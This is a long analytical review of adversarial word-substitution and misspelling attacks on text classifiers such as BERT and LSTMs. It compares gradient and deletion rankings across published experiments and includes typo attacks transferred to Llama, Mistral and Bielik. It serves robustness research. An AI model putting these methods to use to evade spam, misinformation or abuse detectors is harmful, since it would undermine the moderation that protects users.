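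Ranking by the norm also has a statistical justification. An attacker who knows nothing about the directions of the available substitutes might treat them as random. In a space of n dimensions, a random change of length ‖d‖ has a typical effect (its root mean square) of ‖g_i‖ × ‖d‖ / √n, so ranking by the norm is correct if the jumps are about equally long for every word. The typical effect is small, though, at about 3.6% of the maximum when n is 768, and any particular substitute may do much better or worse. Roth and colleagues similarly conclude that an attacker can't predict a change's effect precisely without the direction, but that the norm is still a sound heuristic.

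Some researchers sum or average the entries of the gradient instead. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists the sum as a common choice, and *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the mean with the L2 norm. The sum and the mean both keep a sign, but the sign is hard to interpret. Summing the entries of a raw gradient gives the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same amount, which doesn't correspond to any particular change of word. A gradient of (3, −3) would score zero, although the classifier responds strongly to both dimensions. Averaging makes more sense after multiplying each entry by the matching entry of the embedding, because the result is then the dot product divided by the number of dimensions.

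### A slope at one point and a jump to another

Real classifiers are not linear, and this causes errors in all three scores. An attack can't change a word by a tiny amount, as it can with the brightness of a pixel. To replace "moving" with "touching", it has to jump from one embedding to another, and the slope at "moving" may not hold for the whole distance.

In the worked sentence, replacing "moving" with "touching" lowers the correct label's probability from 0.90 to 0.87. This raises the loss by 0.034, close to the gradient's estimate of 0.03. Removing "moving" lowers the probability to 0.55 and raises the loss by 0.49, but the gradient's estimate for setting its embedding to zeros was only 0.19. (This comparison assumes that a zero embedding has the same effect as a deletion.) In this small space, "moving" is about 0.14 away from "touching" and 0.85 away from the zero vector, so the slope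 could change more over the longer distance.

A change that looks small to a reader can also greatly alter how a classifier represents a word. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked at the word vectors that a character-based classifier computed before and after a one-character edit. After "local" became "loral", the nearest words included "moral" and "coral" but not "local". After "past" became "pas!t", they included "pasturing" and "pastor".

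An extreme case is a unit inside the network that has reached its maximum:

output = min(1, 2a)

Let a be 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent. At a = 1 the output is 1, and it stays at 1 if a moves slightly in either direction, so the gradient is zero. Removing the word takes the output to 0. The norm, gradient times embedding and HotFlip's estimate all give the word no importance, while deletion correctly gives it a score of 1. Such a unit is easy to build from a ReLU, a common component that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, because min(1, 2a) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − 2a). (When two words are redundant, as in the earlier min(1, a + b) example, deletion and gradients both miss them.)

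The slope can also overstate a word's importance. If the output is max(0, 10a − 9), it is again 1 at a = 1 and 0 at a = 0, but the slope at a = 1 is 10. The gradient would therefore predict that removing the word lowers the output by 10, when it actually falls by 1.

Li, Chen and colleagues found something like the saturated case in a real classifier. A simple recurrent network correctly labelled "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but the gradients were large for the second clause and very small for "I hate the movie". Given only "though the plot is interesting", the network confidently predicted positive, so it must have relied on the first clause to label the full sentence negative. They concluded that first derivatives may be only a rough approximation when a model is highly nonlinear. This is one hand-picked sentence and an old kind of network, and their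 LSTM did give the first clause more weight. But using another gradient score in place of the norm would probably not have helped much, because a gradient near zero makes every score built from it small.

A year later, two of the same researchers introduced the erasure method described in the previous section. In that paper Li, Monroe and Jurafsky criticised the earlier work for its "overly strong assumption" that the decision score is a linear combination of the inputs.

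Roth and colleagues point out that gradient scores also assume all the other words stay the same. An attack that changes several words breaks this assumption after its first change. HotFlip therefore computes a new gradient for each altered text and adds up the estimates, while the ranked loop uses the gradient of the original text throughout.

Integrated gradients, which Madsen and colleagues describe, deals with curvature by measuring the slope at several points. It moves in small steps from a neutral input to the real one, averages the gradients along the path and multiplies the average by the total distance. For min(1, 2a), the slope is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 1, so the importance score is also 1, which matches the effect of removal. The method needs a gradient at every step, so it loses some of the speed advantage of using a single gradient.

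### Points that are not words

The intermediate points on that path are not word embeddings, and neither are most points near a real word. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens occupies only 30,000 points in a space of perhaps 768 dimensions, so the direction in which the loss rises most steeply will almost always lead to a point that matches no word. Papernot and colleagues met this problem in 2016, noting that the "set of legitimate word embeddings is finite", and searched the dictionary for the best available match.

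Wallace and colleagues also tried a method closer to those used on images. They moved an embedding a small distance along the gradient, then replaced it with the nearest real token. This took longer to converge than using HotFlip's estimate, which compares real tokens directly. One likely reason is that after a small enough step, the nearest token is still the original one. A larger step reaches other tokens but moves further from the point where the gradient was accurate.

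The gaps between token embeddings also make it unclear what the gradient measures. During ordinary training, a classifier processes only the embeddings of real tokens (though these may shift as it learns), so nothing directly requires it to behave sensibly at points near them. The gradient at a word may therefore reflect behaviour that no real text could produce. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) avoids this problem by replacing a token with its nearest neighbours and measuring how the output changes. This takes more runs of the model but tests only inputs that can occur.

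The attack's rules further restrict the possible substitutions. Suppose word A in the linear example has two permitted synonyms, at (0, 1.5) and (0, 2.5). Both differ from A only in the second dimension, where the gradient is zero, so neither affects the classifier. If word B has a permitted synonym at (0.6, 0.9), using it lowers the margin by 0.5. The gradient norm still ranks A first. Gradient times embedding ranks B first, but only because removal and substitution happen to give the same ranking in this example. HotFlip's estimate also ranks B first, and for the right reason, because the attacker can compute it for the permitted synonyms alone.

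When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to change whole words in film reviews, their rules left few permitted replacements. Each new word had to be the same part of speech as the old one, and the two words' embeddings had to have a cosine similarity of more than 0.8. The attack also could not replace stop words or use another form of the same word. With one or two changes per text, it produced only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. The researchers blamed the strict constraints, which seems right. However, they did not run another search method under the same rules, so the results don't show how much of the failure, if any, was due to errors in the gradient estimates.

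Even when many words are permitted, the one with the best estimate may not be the best in practice. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) says that the approximation "may be loose" and computes the actual loss of the top 50 candidates.

### Confident predictions

A common complaint about gradients is that they stop working when the classifier is very confident, because the loss is then almost flat. The gradients do become tiny. But with two classes, the loss depends on the text only through the margin m, and the chain rule of calculus gives

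g_i = −(1 − F_y) × (gradient of m with respect to e_i)

The factor 1 − F_y is the same for every word in the text. It is 0.1 when the correct label's probability is 0.90 and 0.0005 when the probability is 0.9995. For the same margin gradients, the loss gradients are therefore 200 times smaller in the second case, but the words stay in the same order whether the attacker ranks them by the norm, gradient times embedding or HotFlip's estimate. The same holds if the attacker uses the gradient of the probability instead of the loss, since the common factor is then F_y(1 − F_y).

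The small factor does matter when comparing words from different texts, because a word in a confidently labelled review will seem less important than the same word in a borderline one. It can also cause rounding errors. Papernot and colleagues computed gradients from the logits, before the softmax, because that calculation is more stable. For a two-class attack, the safest choice is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. The gradient of a single logit can rank the words differently, as can BERT-Attack's single-logit score.

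With more than two classes, the loss gradient combines the margins over all the rival labels:

g_i = −Σ F_k × (gradient of z_y − z_k with respect to e_i), summed over every other label k

If all the rivals' probabilities shrink in proportion, every word's gradient shrinks by the same factor and the ranking is again unchanged. The ranking can change if one rival's probability rises relative to another's, because each rival's probability determines how much its margin contributes to the gradient.

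Confidence also explains most of the error in the estimate for removing "moving". At a probability of 0.90, the loss gradient of (−0.2, 0.1) corresponds to a margin gradient of (2, −1). Multiplying this by the embedding gives a predicted fall in the margin of 1.9, close to the actual fall of 2.0. Most of the error therefore comes from converting margin to loss, because the loss rises more steeply as confidence falls. This makes the predicted changes in the loss too small but doesn't affect the ranking.

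A saturated unit inside the network can change the order of the words. In the min(1, 2a) example, the word that acts through the saturated unit gets a gradient of zero, while words that act through other units keep theirs. Computing the gradient from the logits doesn't fix this, just as it doesn't fix deletion when words are redundant. A classifier may well have more saturated units on texts it is confident about, which could make confidence look like the cause of the wrong order, but the final softmax doesn't cause it.

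### Words in several pieces

BERT can split a word into several tokens, each with its own gradient, so an attack that replaces whole words has to combine the tokens' scores. *Inseq* (2023), a paper on a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, calls such aggregation "fundamental but often overlooked".

Yoo and colleagues average over a word's pieces, as do Yoo and Qi in A2T. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) and *Learning to Explain* (2026) take the highest-scoring piece. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds the pieces together, though its scores come from SHAP, a method based on hiding different combinations of tokens. The rule can decide which word an attack tries first. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unforgettable" into three pieces and keeps "dull" whole:

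| Word | Gradient norms of its pieces | Average | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unforgettable | 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| dull | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The average puts "dull" first, while the sum and the maximum put "unforgettable" first.

For gradient times embedding, it makes sense to add the scores of a word's pieces, because removing the word removes all of them, and the linear estimate of several changes made together is the sum of the separate estimates. Averaging would divide the estimated effect of "unforgettable" by three just because the tokenizer split it into three pieces. This reasoning doesn't apply to gradient norms, because a norm doesn't estimate the effect of any particular change. Adding norms favours words with many pieces, and averaging them can hide one influential piece among several unimportant ones. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced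 Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) uses the number of pieces in its formula so that the score won't depend on how the tokenizer divides the word, and leaves out punctuation marks.

A word's score also depends on whether the attack combines the gradients of its pieces before or after taking the norm. If two pieces have gradients of (2, 0) and (−2, 0), averaging the vectors first gives (0, 0), which has a norm of zero. Taking the norms first gives 2 and 2, which average to 2. Yoo and colleagues, and Yoo and Qi, write that they average over sub-words, which could mean either order.

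HotFlip's estimate is also hard to apply to word pieces, because it subtracts one old embedding from one new one. If a three-piece synonym replaces a one-piece word, two of the new pieces have no old embedding to subtract, and the later tokens shift. Wallace and colleagues faced a related problem when they attacked GPT-2, a language model that also uses word pieces. Replacing a token could change how the tokenizer divided the surrounding text, so after each replacement they converted the phrase back into text and split it again. This rarely affected their search, but their phrases were only about three to six tokens long.

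## Which ranking makes attacks succeed more often?

In most direct comparisons, attacks that ranked words by deletion did at least as well as those that used gradient saliency, but the size of the advantage varied widely. In a 2018 experiment that used misspellings, deletion did two to four times as much damage as gradient saliency. In a 2020 experiment that used synonyms, the two methods were within about two percentage points of each other in ten of fifteen tests. The advantage probably varies mainly because misspelling a word can affect a classifier in the same way as removing it, while replacing it with a synonym usually doesn't.

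### Attacks that misspell or mask words

Gao and colleagues compared the two methods in the paper that introduced DeepWordBug. They attacked two classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM that read whole words and a CNN that read single characters. The eight datasets included news stories, product reviews and spam. Every attack could make up to 30 character edits per text, and all attacks on the same classifier made the same kind of edit, so they differed only in how they chose their targets. With the LSTM, each edit replaced one letter of a chosen word, as in "Arxist" for "Artist", so an attack could misspell up to 30 words.

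The table shows the average loss of accuracy as a share of the original accuracy. If an attack cuts accuracy from 90.5% to 36.1%, for example, the loss is 60.1%.

| Ranking | Loss, word-based LSTM | Loss, character-based CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Gradient | 16.5% | 22.1% |
| Replace-1 (placeholder) | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Temporal head | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Temporal tail | 68.1% | 31.8% |
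| Head and tail combined | 64.4% | 30.4% |

Replace-1 reduced accuracy more than the gradient attack on all eight datasets with the LSTM and on seven with the CNN. The exception was a set of Enron emails, where the gradient attack cut the CNN's accuracy from 95.6% to 69.0% and Replace-1 cut it to 76.4%.

With the LSTM, the tail score, which compares the text from a word onwards with the text after that word, did even better than Replace-1 on seven of the eight datasets. This may be because an attack that changes 30 words needs to find redundant ones. Replace-1 scores these too low, while the tail score can still detect a word that repeats an earlier point. With the CNN, the tail score did worse than Replace-1 on every dataset, and the head score did about as badly as random order.

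The paper's results for the gradient attack on the LSTM with AG's News, a collection of news stories, are inconsistent. They list an accuracy of 48.5% after the attack and a loss of 10.13%, but a fall from 90.5% to 48.5% is a loss of 46.4%. The next row, for a different dataset, also lists 10.13%, where it roughly matches the accuracies, so someone may have copied it into the wrong row. If the 48.5% accuracy is right, the gradient attack's average loss with the LSTM rises from 16.5% to 21.0%, still only a third of the loss from Replace-1.

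The random-order result for AG's News also looks odd, because accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 89.3%. The stories average about 41 words, so misspelling 30 of them should leave the LSTM unable to recognize nearly three-quarters of the words in a typical story. The random attack may have changed fewer words than the limit allowed.

*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compared deletion and gradients on three more classifiers: a word-based CNN for film reviews, an LSTM that sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics, and a character-based CNN for news. The saliency attack ranked words or characters by the L1 norm of the gradient. The deletion attack, Delete-1, ranked them by how much the predicted label's probability fell when it replaced each one in turn with padding (the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length). Both attacks then masked up to five top-ranked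 words or ten top-ranked characters per text as "unknown".

Yang and colleagues plotted their results as curves without giving the values. Their summary table lists the success rate of Delete-1 as "High" and that of saliency as "Medium". On the character-based CNN, only their own Greedy Attack did better than Delete-1.

Both experiments favoured deletion, because the attacks made almost the same change that the deletion score measures. The word-based LSTM treats nearly every misspelling as "unknown", the same placeholder that Replace-1 uses. Gao and colleagues also tried swapping, deleting and inserting letters, and found that the kind of misspelling made little difference. For the first word that the attack changes, Replace-1 directly measures the effect of the misspelling.

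Gao and colleagues concluded that the "gradient is not a good measurement of token importance", but their evidence doesn't quite support this. They derived Replace-1 from a linear approximation that multiplies the gradient by the change in the input, but their gradient attack used only the size of the gradient. A white-box attacker would also have known the change, since each misspelling moves a word's embedding to the embedding of "unknown". The attacker could have ranked words by g_i · (e_unknown − e_i), which estimates the same effect that Replace-1 measures. The experiment shows that the norm of the gradient is a poor guide to which words to misspell, but it doesn't test a ranking that also uses the gradient's direction.

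The norm's lack of a sign probably did extra harm here because DeepWordBug misspells the highest-ranked words without checking whether each change helps. If the norm ranks "dull" highly in a positive review, the attack hides a word that counted against the correct label, a mistake that Replace-1 avoids.

### Attacks that use synonyms

Yoo and colleagues tested whether deletion keeps its advantage when the attack replaces words with synonyms. They used the ranked loop described earlier and changed only the ranking. They attacked BERT and an LSTM on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 single sentences from film reviews (the MR dataset). They also attacked BERT on 1,000 examples from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

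They ran each attack with three sources of substitutes. The first was a word's nearest neighbours among GloVe embeddings that earlier researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms closer together. The second was WordNet, a database of relations between English words, including synonymy. The third was HowNet, a database that describes each word's meaning as a combination of basic units. Every substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word and score at least 0.9 on automatic similarity measures. The attacks skipped stop words, could change each word only once and had no query limit.

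The table gives attack success rates in 15 settings, which combine five classifier-dataset pairs with three sources of substitutes. For each setting, it lists the rate with the placeholder ranking, then the rate with the gradient ranking.

| Classifier and data | GloVe | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | 33.2% / 33.2% | 55.3% / 53.7% | 92.3% / 77.6% |
| BERT, MR | 17.8% / 19.8% | 55.6% / 53.4% | 53.6% / 56.6% |
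| BERT, SNLI | 19.3% / 18.8% | 47.3% / 46.9% | 85.1% / 68.4% |
| LSTM, Yelp | 49.3% / 49.3% | 75.8% / 75.3% | 95.2% / 90.0% |
| LSTM, MR | 35.8% / 35.4% | 72.0% / 72.8% | 81.0% / 76.6% |

The placeholder ranking was ahead in ten settings, tied in two and behind in three. Its average lead was 2.7 percentage points, mostly because of the five HowNet settings, where the lead averaged 7.6 points. In the other ten settings, it averaged 0.3 points.

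All three of its losses were on MR, the smallest sample. The largest was 3.0 points, or 15 of the 500 sentences. If the two attacks had used separate random samples of that size, such a difference could easily arise by chance. They used the same sentences, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to calculate it. The gaps of 14.7 and 16.7 points with BERT and HowNet, on 1,000 examples each, are much too large to be sampling error.

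The result for BERT on SNLI with HowNet is especially strange because the gradient attack succeeded on 68.4% of examples, while an attack that changed words in random order succeeded on 82.6%. To do so much worse than random order, the gradient ranking must have consistently put the wrong words first, or the code had an error. Yoo and colleagues don't comment on the result. With the other two sources of substitutes on SNLI, the gradient did slightly better than random order. Without the HowNet result for BERT on SNLI, the placeholder's average lead falls to 1.7 points overall and 5.3 points with HowNet.

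Yoo and colleagues also tested plain deletion and the PWWS ranking, which combines the effect of the placeholder with the effect of the best substitute. The next table shows each ranking's average lead over the gradient, in percentage points. A negative number means the gradient did better.

| Ranking | GloVe | WordNet | HowNet | All 15 settings | Equal to or better than the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
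| Placeholder | −0.2 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 12 of 15 |
| Deletion | −0.4 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 2.3 | 9 of 15 |
| PWWS | 1.7 | 2.9 | 14.0 | 6.2 | 15 of 15 |

The paper states that the placeholder and deletion rankings both matched or beat the gradient in 12 of the 15 settings. Its figures support this for the placeholder, but deletion matched or beat the gradient in only nine. Deletion and the placeholder still had very similar success rates, and outside HowNet neither differed meaningfully from the gradient.

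The share of words changed follows the same pattern. On texts that every search method had attacked successfully, the placeholder attack changed an average of 7.8% of the words across the 15 settings, the gradient attack 8.2% and PWWS 6.1%. The gradient attack's disadvantage was largest against the LSTM on Yelp reviews. With HowNet substitutes, for example, it changed 5.3% of the words and the placeholder attack changed 3.5%.

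These results contradict the view of Jin and colleagues that gradients make choosing words trivial for a white-box attacker. PWWS, a black-box ranking, beat the gradient norm in every setting, which would not happen if the gradient norm reliably identified the best words to change. Yoo and colleagues concluded more cautiously that the placeholder and deletion rankings are "excellent substitutes" for the gradient in black-box attacks. They still treated the gradient as the standard to match, but their results suggest that, on success rate alone, a white-box attacker would do at least as well with the placeholder ranking as with the gradient norm.

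### Why the advantage shrank

Differences in how success was measured do not explain the large gap between the two experiments. The relative loss of accuracy that Gao and colleagues reported is nearly the same as an attack success rate, since both give the share of correct predictions that the attack makes wrong. They can differ slightly because DeepWordBug may also alter texts that the classifier already gets wrong, and may accidentally correct some. Replace-1 led the gradient by about 47 points on the LSTM, or 42 with the corrected figure, compared with 2.7 in the synonym experiment.

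The best explanation is that a deletion score predicts the effect of a misspelling much better than the effect of a synonym. In the earlier example of "a dull but oddly moving film", deletion ranks "moving" first, and that is the best word to misspell. For a synonym attack, though, replacing "oddly" with "weirdly" does more damage than replacing "moving" with "touching".

The results for PWWS support this explanation. PWWS tries the permitted substitutes before it ranks the words, so its score partly measures the change that the attack will make. It beat the placeholder ranking in all 15 settings, by an average of 3.5 points, which is more than the placeholder's average lead over the gradient. In the most extreme case, with BERT on MR and HowNet substitutes, PWWS succeeded on 73.6% of sentences, against 53.6% for the placeholder and 56.6% for the gradient. In that setting, the effect of removing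 a word did little to predict which synonym would do the most damage.

If matching the score to the change helps deletion, it should also help the gradient when the attack makes small moves between embeddings, because a gradient is most accurate near its starting point. Singh, Jindal and colleagues (2021) tested something close to this in *Robustness Tests of NLP Machine Learning Models*. They attacked a CNN that sorted complaints to a US financial regulator into four product categories, replacing a fixed share of the words with their nearest neighbours among the GloVe embeddings used to initialise the CNN. They compared the gradient with LIME, which removes many combinations of words and fits a linear model to the results.

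| Share of words replaced | Accuracy, gradient ranking | Accuracy, LIME ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| 5% | 77% | 79% |
| 10% | 73% | 77% |
| 20% | 72% | 71% |
| 30% | 68% | 75% |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so the gradient did better at three of the four levels. Singh, Jindal and colleagues concluded that attacks are stronger when they use information from inside the model. This may be true of their CNN, but they didn't test plain deletion, and LIME is an imperfect stand-in for it. When Fazla and colleagues attacked a bidirectional LSTM trained to detect misinformation, ranking words by masking each one worked better than LIME on every dataset. Plain deletion might have done better than LIME on the complaints as well.

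The three sources of substitutes in the synonym experiment also give some support to the idea that the gradient does best when the changes are small. For GloVe neighbours, Yoo and colleagues required the old and new words to have similar embeddings, and the gradient was marginally ahead of the placeholder. For WordNet and HowNet, they had no such rule, and the placeholder was ahead. But the size of the search space could also explain this pattern, because every ranking leads to nearly the same attack when only a few words in a text have any permitted substitute. Judging by the number of queries that full greedy search needed, HowNet offered the most permitted substitutes in all five combinations of classifier and dataset, and GloVe the fewest.

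The type of classifier is a less convincing explanation. DeepWordBug's largest gap was with an LSTM, so gradients may be unusually unreliable for LSTMs. If so, the placeholder should also have had a larger lead with the LSTM than with BERT in the synonym experiment. Instead, on the two datasets where Yoo and colleagues attacked both classifiers, its lead averaged 1.6 points with the LSTM and 2.3 with BERT, although their LSTM was not identical to DeepWordBug's.

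The limit on changes probably matters more. DeepWordBug stops after 30 edits, so a bad ranking can use up all of them on unimportant words. The attacks in the synonym experiment could continue until they had tried every word, so they would eventually reach even an important word at the bottom of the list. If each synonym changed the margin by a fixed amount regardless of the other words, and the attack accepted only synonyms that helped, trying every word would produce the same final text under any ranking. The success rate would then be the same for every ranking, and a bad one would only make the attack change more words before it succeeded.

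Real classifiers are more complicated. The effect of a synonym depends on the words around it, and the loop, as Yoo and colleagues print it, accepts the best available substitute even when it makes the classifier more confident. The order can therefore still affect whether the attack succeeds. But removing the limit on changes should make a bad ranking matter less, which helps explain why the differences were small in most settings.

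An attack can also compensate for a bad ranking by choosing its replacements well. The synonym attacks test every permitted substitute at each position and keep the most damaging one. DeepWordBug, however, makes one random misspelling in each chosen word and never checks the result, so its success depends almost entirely on the ranking. Roth and colleagues similarly write that the assumptions behind the gradient estimate probably fail in most cases, but that a gradient-based search can usually find an adversarial example anyway.

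Yang and colleagues (2020), in the journal version of their paper, show how much the replacement can matter. Their Greedy Attack scores words in essentially the same way as Delete-1, by masking each one and recording how much the predicted label's probability falls. Delete-1 then masks the chosen words, while Greedy Attack replaces each with whichever similar word lowers that probability most. On film reviews averaging about 326 words, Delete-1 had to change an average of 18.2 words to flip the label, and Greedy Attack only 2.1.

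An attack that combined gradient saliency with gradient-guided replacements needed 9.2 changes, about half as many as Delete-1. However, the two attacks replaced words in different ways. Given the size of the difference between Delete-1 and Greedy Attack, the replacements rather than the gradient ranking could easily account for the result.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) also had success with a gradient ranking in *TEXTBUGGER*, where the attack tested its changes on the classifier. TextBugger tries five alterations for each chosen word: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a character with one that looks similar or is nearby on the keyboard, and replacing the word with a close neighbour in embedding space. It keeps whichever lowers the classifier's confidence most. With a gradient ranking, it fooled logistic regression, CNN and LSTM classifiers on 80% to 95%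 of film reviews while changing 4% to 10% of the words.

By comparison, the gradient version of DeepWordBug reduced the LSTM's accuracy by only 8% to 18% on datasets of product and business reviews, even though it could misspell up to 30 words. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and datasets differed, but it suggests that a gradient ranking can be good enough for a strong attack, even one that relies mainly on misspellings, if the attack tests several changes to each word. TextBugger doesn't show whether deletion would have done better, because Li, Ji and colleagues used deletion only for black-box attacks and never ran both rankings on the same classifier.

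The score matched the change less closely with DeepWordBug's character-based CNN than with the LSTM. Replace-1 hides a character, but the attack substitutes a different character, which the CNN can still process. Replace-1 still led the gradient by about 27 points, a large gap though much smaller than with the LSTM, so a close match can't fully explain its lead. The limit of 30 edits was also tighter for the CNN, since its texts averaged more than 600 characters, and the attack again did not check whether each change helped.

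The evidence suggests that all three factors contributed. The synonym experiment used changes that deletion predicts less well, let the attacks change as many words as they needed, and let them choose the best replacement at each position. None of these experiments varies one factor while holding the other two fixed, so we can't tell how much each one mattered. The most informative test would be to rerun the loop of Yoo and colleagues on the same LSTM with misspellings instead of synonyms. If the gap between the placeholder and gradient rankings grew to tens of points, the main cause would be how well the ranking score matches the type of change.

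### Newer classifiers

DeepWordBug's results may not hold for newer classifiers, because most no longer treat a misspelled word as "unknown". BERT and later transformers would split "Arxist" into several familiar tokens, which might preserve some of the original word's meaning. A deletion score would then no longer exactly measure the effect of a misspelling, although it could still predict that effect better than a gradient norm.

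*Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, the closest recent experiment, compared several ways of ranking words, some based on gradients and some on altering the input, in attacks on three Polish BERT-type transformer classifiers. SHAP, a removal-based method that hides different combinations of tokens, had the highest success rate. The classifiers' tasks included detecting unfair contract clauses, recognising cyberbullying and rating product reviews. Most of the attacks' changes were typing errors, such as "sła6a" for "słaba" ("poor"), though some replaced a word with a related one.

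SHAP can detect redundant words that single deletions miss, so its success doesn't prove that plain deletion would have won. The researchers criticised both plain deletion and simple gradient saliency as unfaithful to the model. Unlike the 2018 and 2020 comparisons, this one also tested gradient times embedding, a gradient score that uses direction.

The researchers then used the SHAP ranking from one of these classifiers to attack the large language models Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and the Polish model Bielik. They asked each model to classify the original and altered texts without further training. Some attacks worked well, such as typing errors that imitated neighbouring keys, which changed the label on 35% of cyberbullying messages with Mistral and 45% with the first version of Bielik. But at this stage the researchers used only the smaller classifier's SHAP ranking, so the results don't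 show whether gradients from the language models themselves would have chosen better words.

Other recent studies compare different forms of deletion. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) covers attacks on six classifiers, including ones built on T5 and Llama 3, and looks for ways to find important words with fewer queries. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes an attack that asks a language model how confident it is in its answer, then ranks words by how much removing each one changes that stated confidence. The attack uses deletion because, unlike gradient saliency, deletion needs no access to the model's inner workings.

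Gradients seem to remain informative in at least some newer work. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), a paper on detecting adversarial texts, tests how well different rankings find the words an attacker has already changed. Gradient scores ranked those words higher than attention scores did, especially when the attack had replaced whole words. However, finding changed words is a different task from choosing words in an unaltered text, and the reported comparison is with attention, not deletion.

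As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have repeated Yoo and colleagues' comparison on classifiers built on large language models, with the same substitutes and constraints for both rankings. One obstacle is that many of the strongest models are available only through online services that don't provide gradients. But Llama 3's weights are public, so researchers could run both methods on a classifier built on it.

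## How much does the order of words matter at all?

The order in which an attack changes words matters a great deal if the attack may change only a few of them, but much less if it can keep going until it has tried every word. This explains two results that seem to contradict each other. In both experiments, researchers replaced a deletion-based ranking with a random order without changing how they chose substitutes. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler mostly stopped working, while Yoo and colleagues found that their attack's success rate fell by only about four percentage points on average.

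### The apparent contradiction

Jin and colleagues' test was an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what it contributes. The target classifier was BERT. I calculated the attack success rates in the table from their accuracies.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy after ranked attack | Accuracy after random attack | Success, ranked | Success, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
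| MR (film-review sentences) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% | 86.6% | 20.6% |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% | 86.7% | 14.2% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% | 95.5% | 33.8% |

They concluded that the ranking is "crucial to the algorithm".

Yoo and colleagues tried a random order in the same 15 settings as their other rankings. The placeholder ranking had a higher success rate than the random order in all 15, but usually only slightly.

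| Source of substitutes | Placeholder's average lead over random order | Smallest and largest lead |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.6 points | 0.2 and 3.3 |
| WordNet | 1.2 points | 0.2 and 2.2 |
| HowNet | 9.4 points | 2.5 and 20.0 |

Both groups attacked BERT on MR. Attacking words in random order lowered TextFooler's success rate by 66 points, but lowered that of Yoo and colleagues' attack by only 0.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the source of substitutes.

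### Three random words or all twenty

Jin and colleagues limited the random attack to the share of words that the ranked attack had changed. On MR, this was 16.7%, or about three words in a typical 20-word sentence. Yoo and colleagues set no such limit, so their random attack could continue through the whole text.

Suppose a 20-word text gets a new label only if the attack replaces two particular words. Of the 1,140 ways to pick three words out of 20, only 18 include both necessary words, because the third pick can be any of the remaining 18. Three random picks therefore succeed with probability 18/1140, or about 1.6%. Ten picks would succeed 24% of the time, and 15 picks 55%. An attack that goes through all 20 words always reaches both, so it succeeds under any order if the other changes do no harm.

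The order still affects how much of the text changes. A perfect ranking puts the two necessary words first, so the attack stops after two changes. In a random order, the later of the two comes at position 14 on average. If every word has a substitute, the attack will have changed 14 words by then, and the result may hardly resemble the original.

Real texts are easier to attack than this example, since changing one word is often enough and several different combinations may work. That is presumably why TextFooler still succeeded on a fifth of the MR sentences when it picked words at random.

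The limit in the TextFooler experiment also applied only to the random attack. The ranked attack could change as many words as it needed, and 16.7% is the average share of words it changed. Jin and colleagues don't say whether they used that average as the limit for every text or matched the number of changes text by text, but either method favours the ranking. If they used the average, the ranked attack would also have done worse under the same limit. For example, if it needed one change for half of its texts and five for the other half, its average would be three, and a limit of three would stop it on the second half. If they matched the changes text by text, the random attack had only one try at any text that the ranked attack had flipped with a single change.

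Stop words may have widened the gap further. TextFooler filters them out during the ranking step, which the ablation removed. If the ablation also removed the filter, the random attack may have used some of its few picks on words that almost never affect the label.

An attacker who wants the altered text to stay close to the original can change only a few words, and the experiment shows that choosing three at random works poorly. But it can't show that an attack without a ranking would fail if it could keep changing words.

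### A limit on similarity is also a limit on changes

Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews, using HowNet substitutes and no limit on the number of words. The success rate was 92.3% with the placeholder ranking and 72.3% with random order, so the full pass doesn't explain all of their results.

One likely reason is that the rules on meaning limited how much the attack could change each text in total. In the HowNet settings, the altered text had to score at least 0.9 on BERTScore, which compares two texts using BERT's embeddings of their words. The attack compared each new version with the original text, so every change used up some of the permitted difference. A random order could use it up on unimportant words, leaving no permitted substitutes for the important ones. The attack had the most opportunities to waste changes with HowNet on Yelp, because HowNet offered the most substitutes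 and Yelp had the longest texts. Yoo and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they used the same BERTScore rule with GloVe substitutes, where the gap on Yelp was only 3.3 points. But the GloVe settings had an additional rule that left most words with no substitute at all, so the attack had fewer opportunities to waste changes.

### When there is little to choose from

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) examined that additional rule in *Don't Search for a Search Method*. They had adapted an image-recognition attack that estimates gradients from queries, and were surprised that it barely improved on much simpler methods. They suspected that the standard tests required too little searching for a better method to show an advantage.

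The GloVe rule required a substitute's embedding to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original word's. Berger and colleagues counted the neighbours that met this rule for each of the 65,713 words in the embedding table. The average was 0.72 across all words and 2.63 among words that had any, so only about 27% of the words had a permitted neighbour. These figures are upper bounds, because the attack also required the same part of speech and a high BERTScore.

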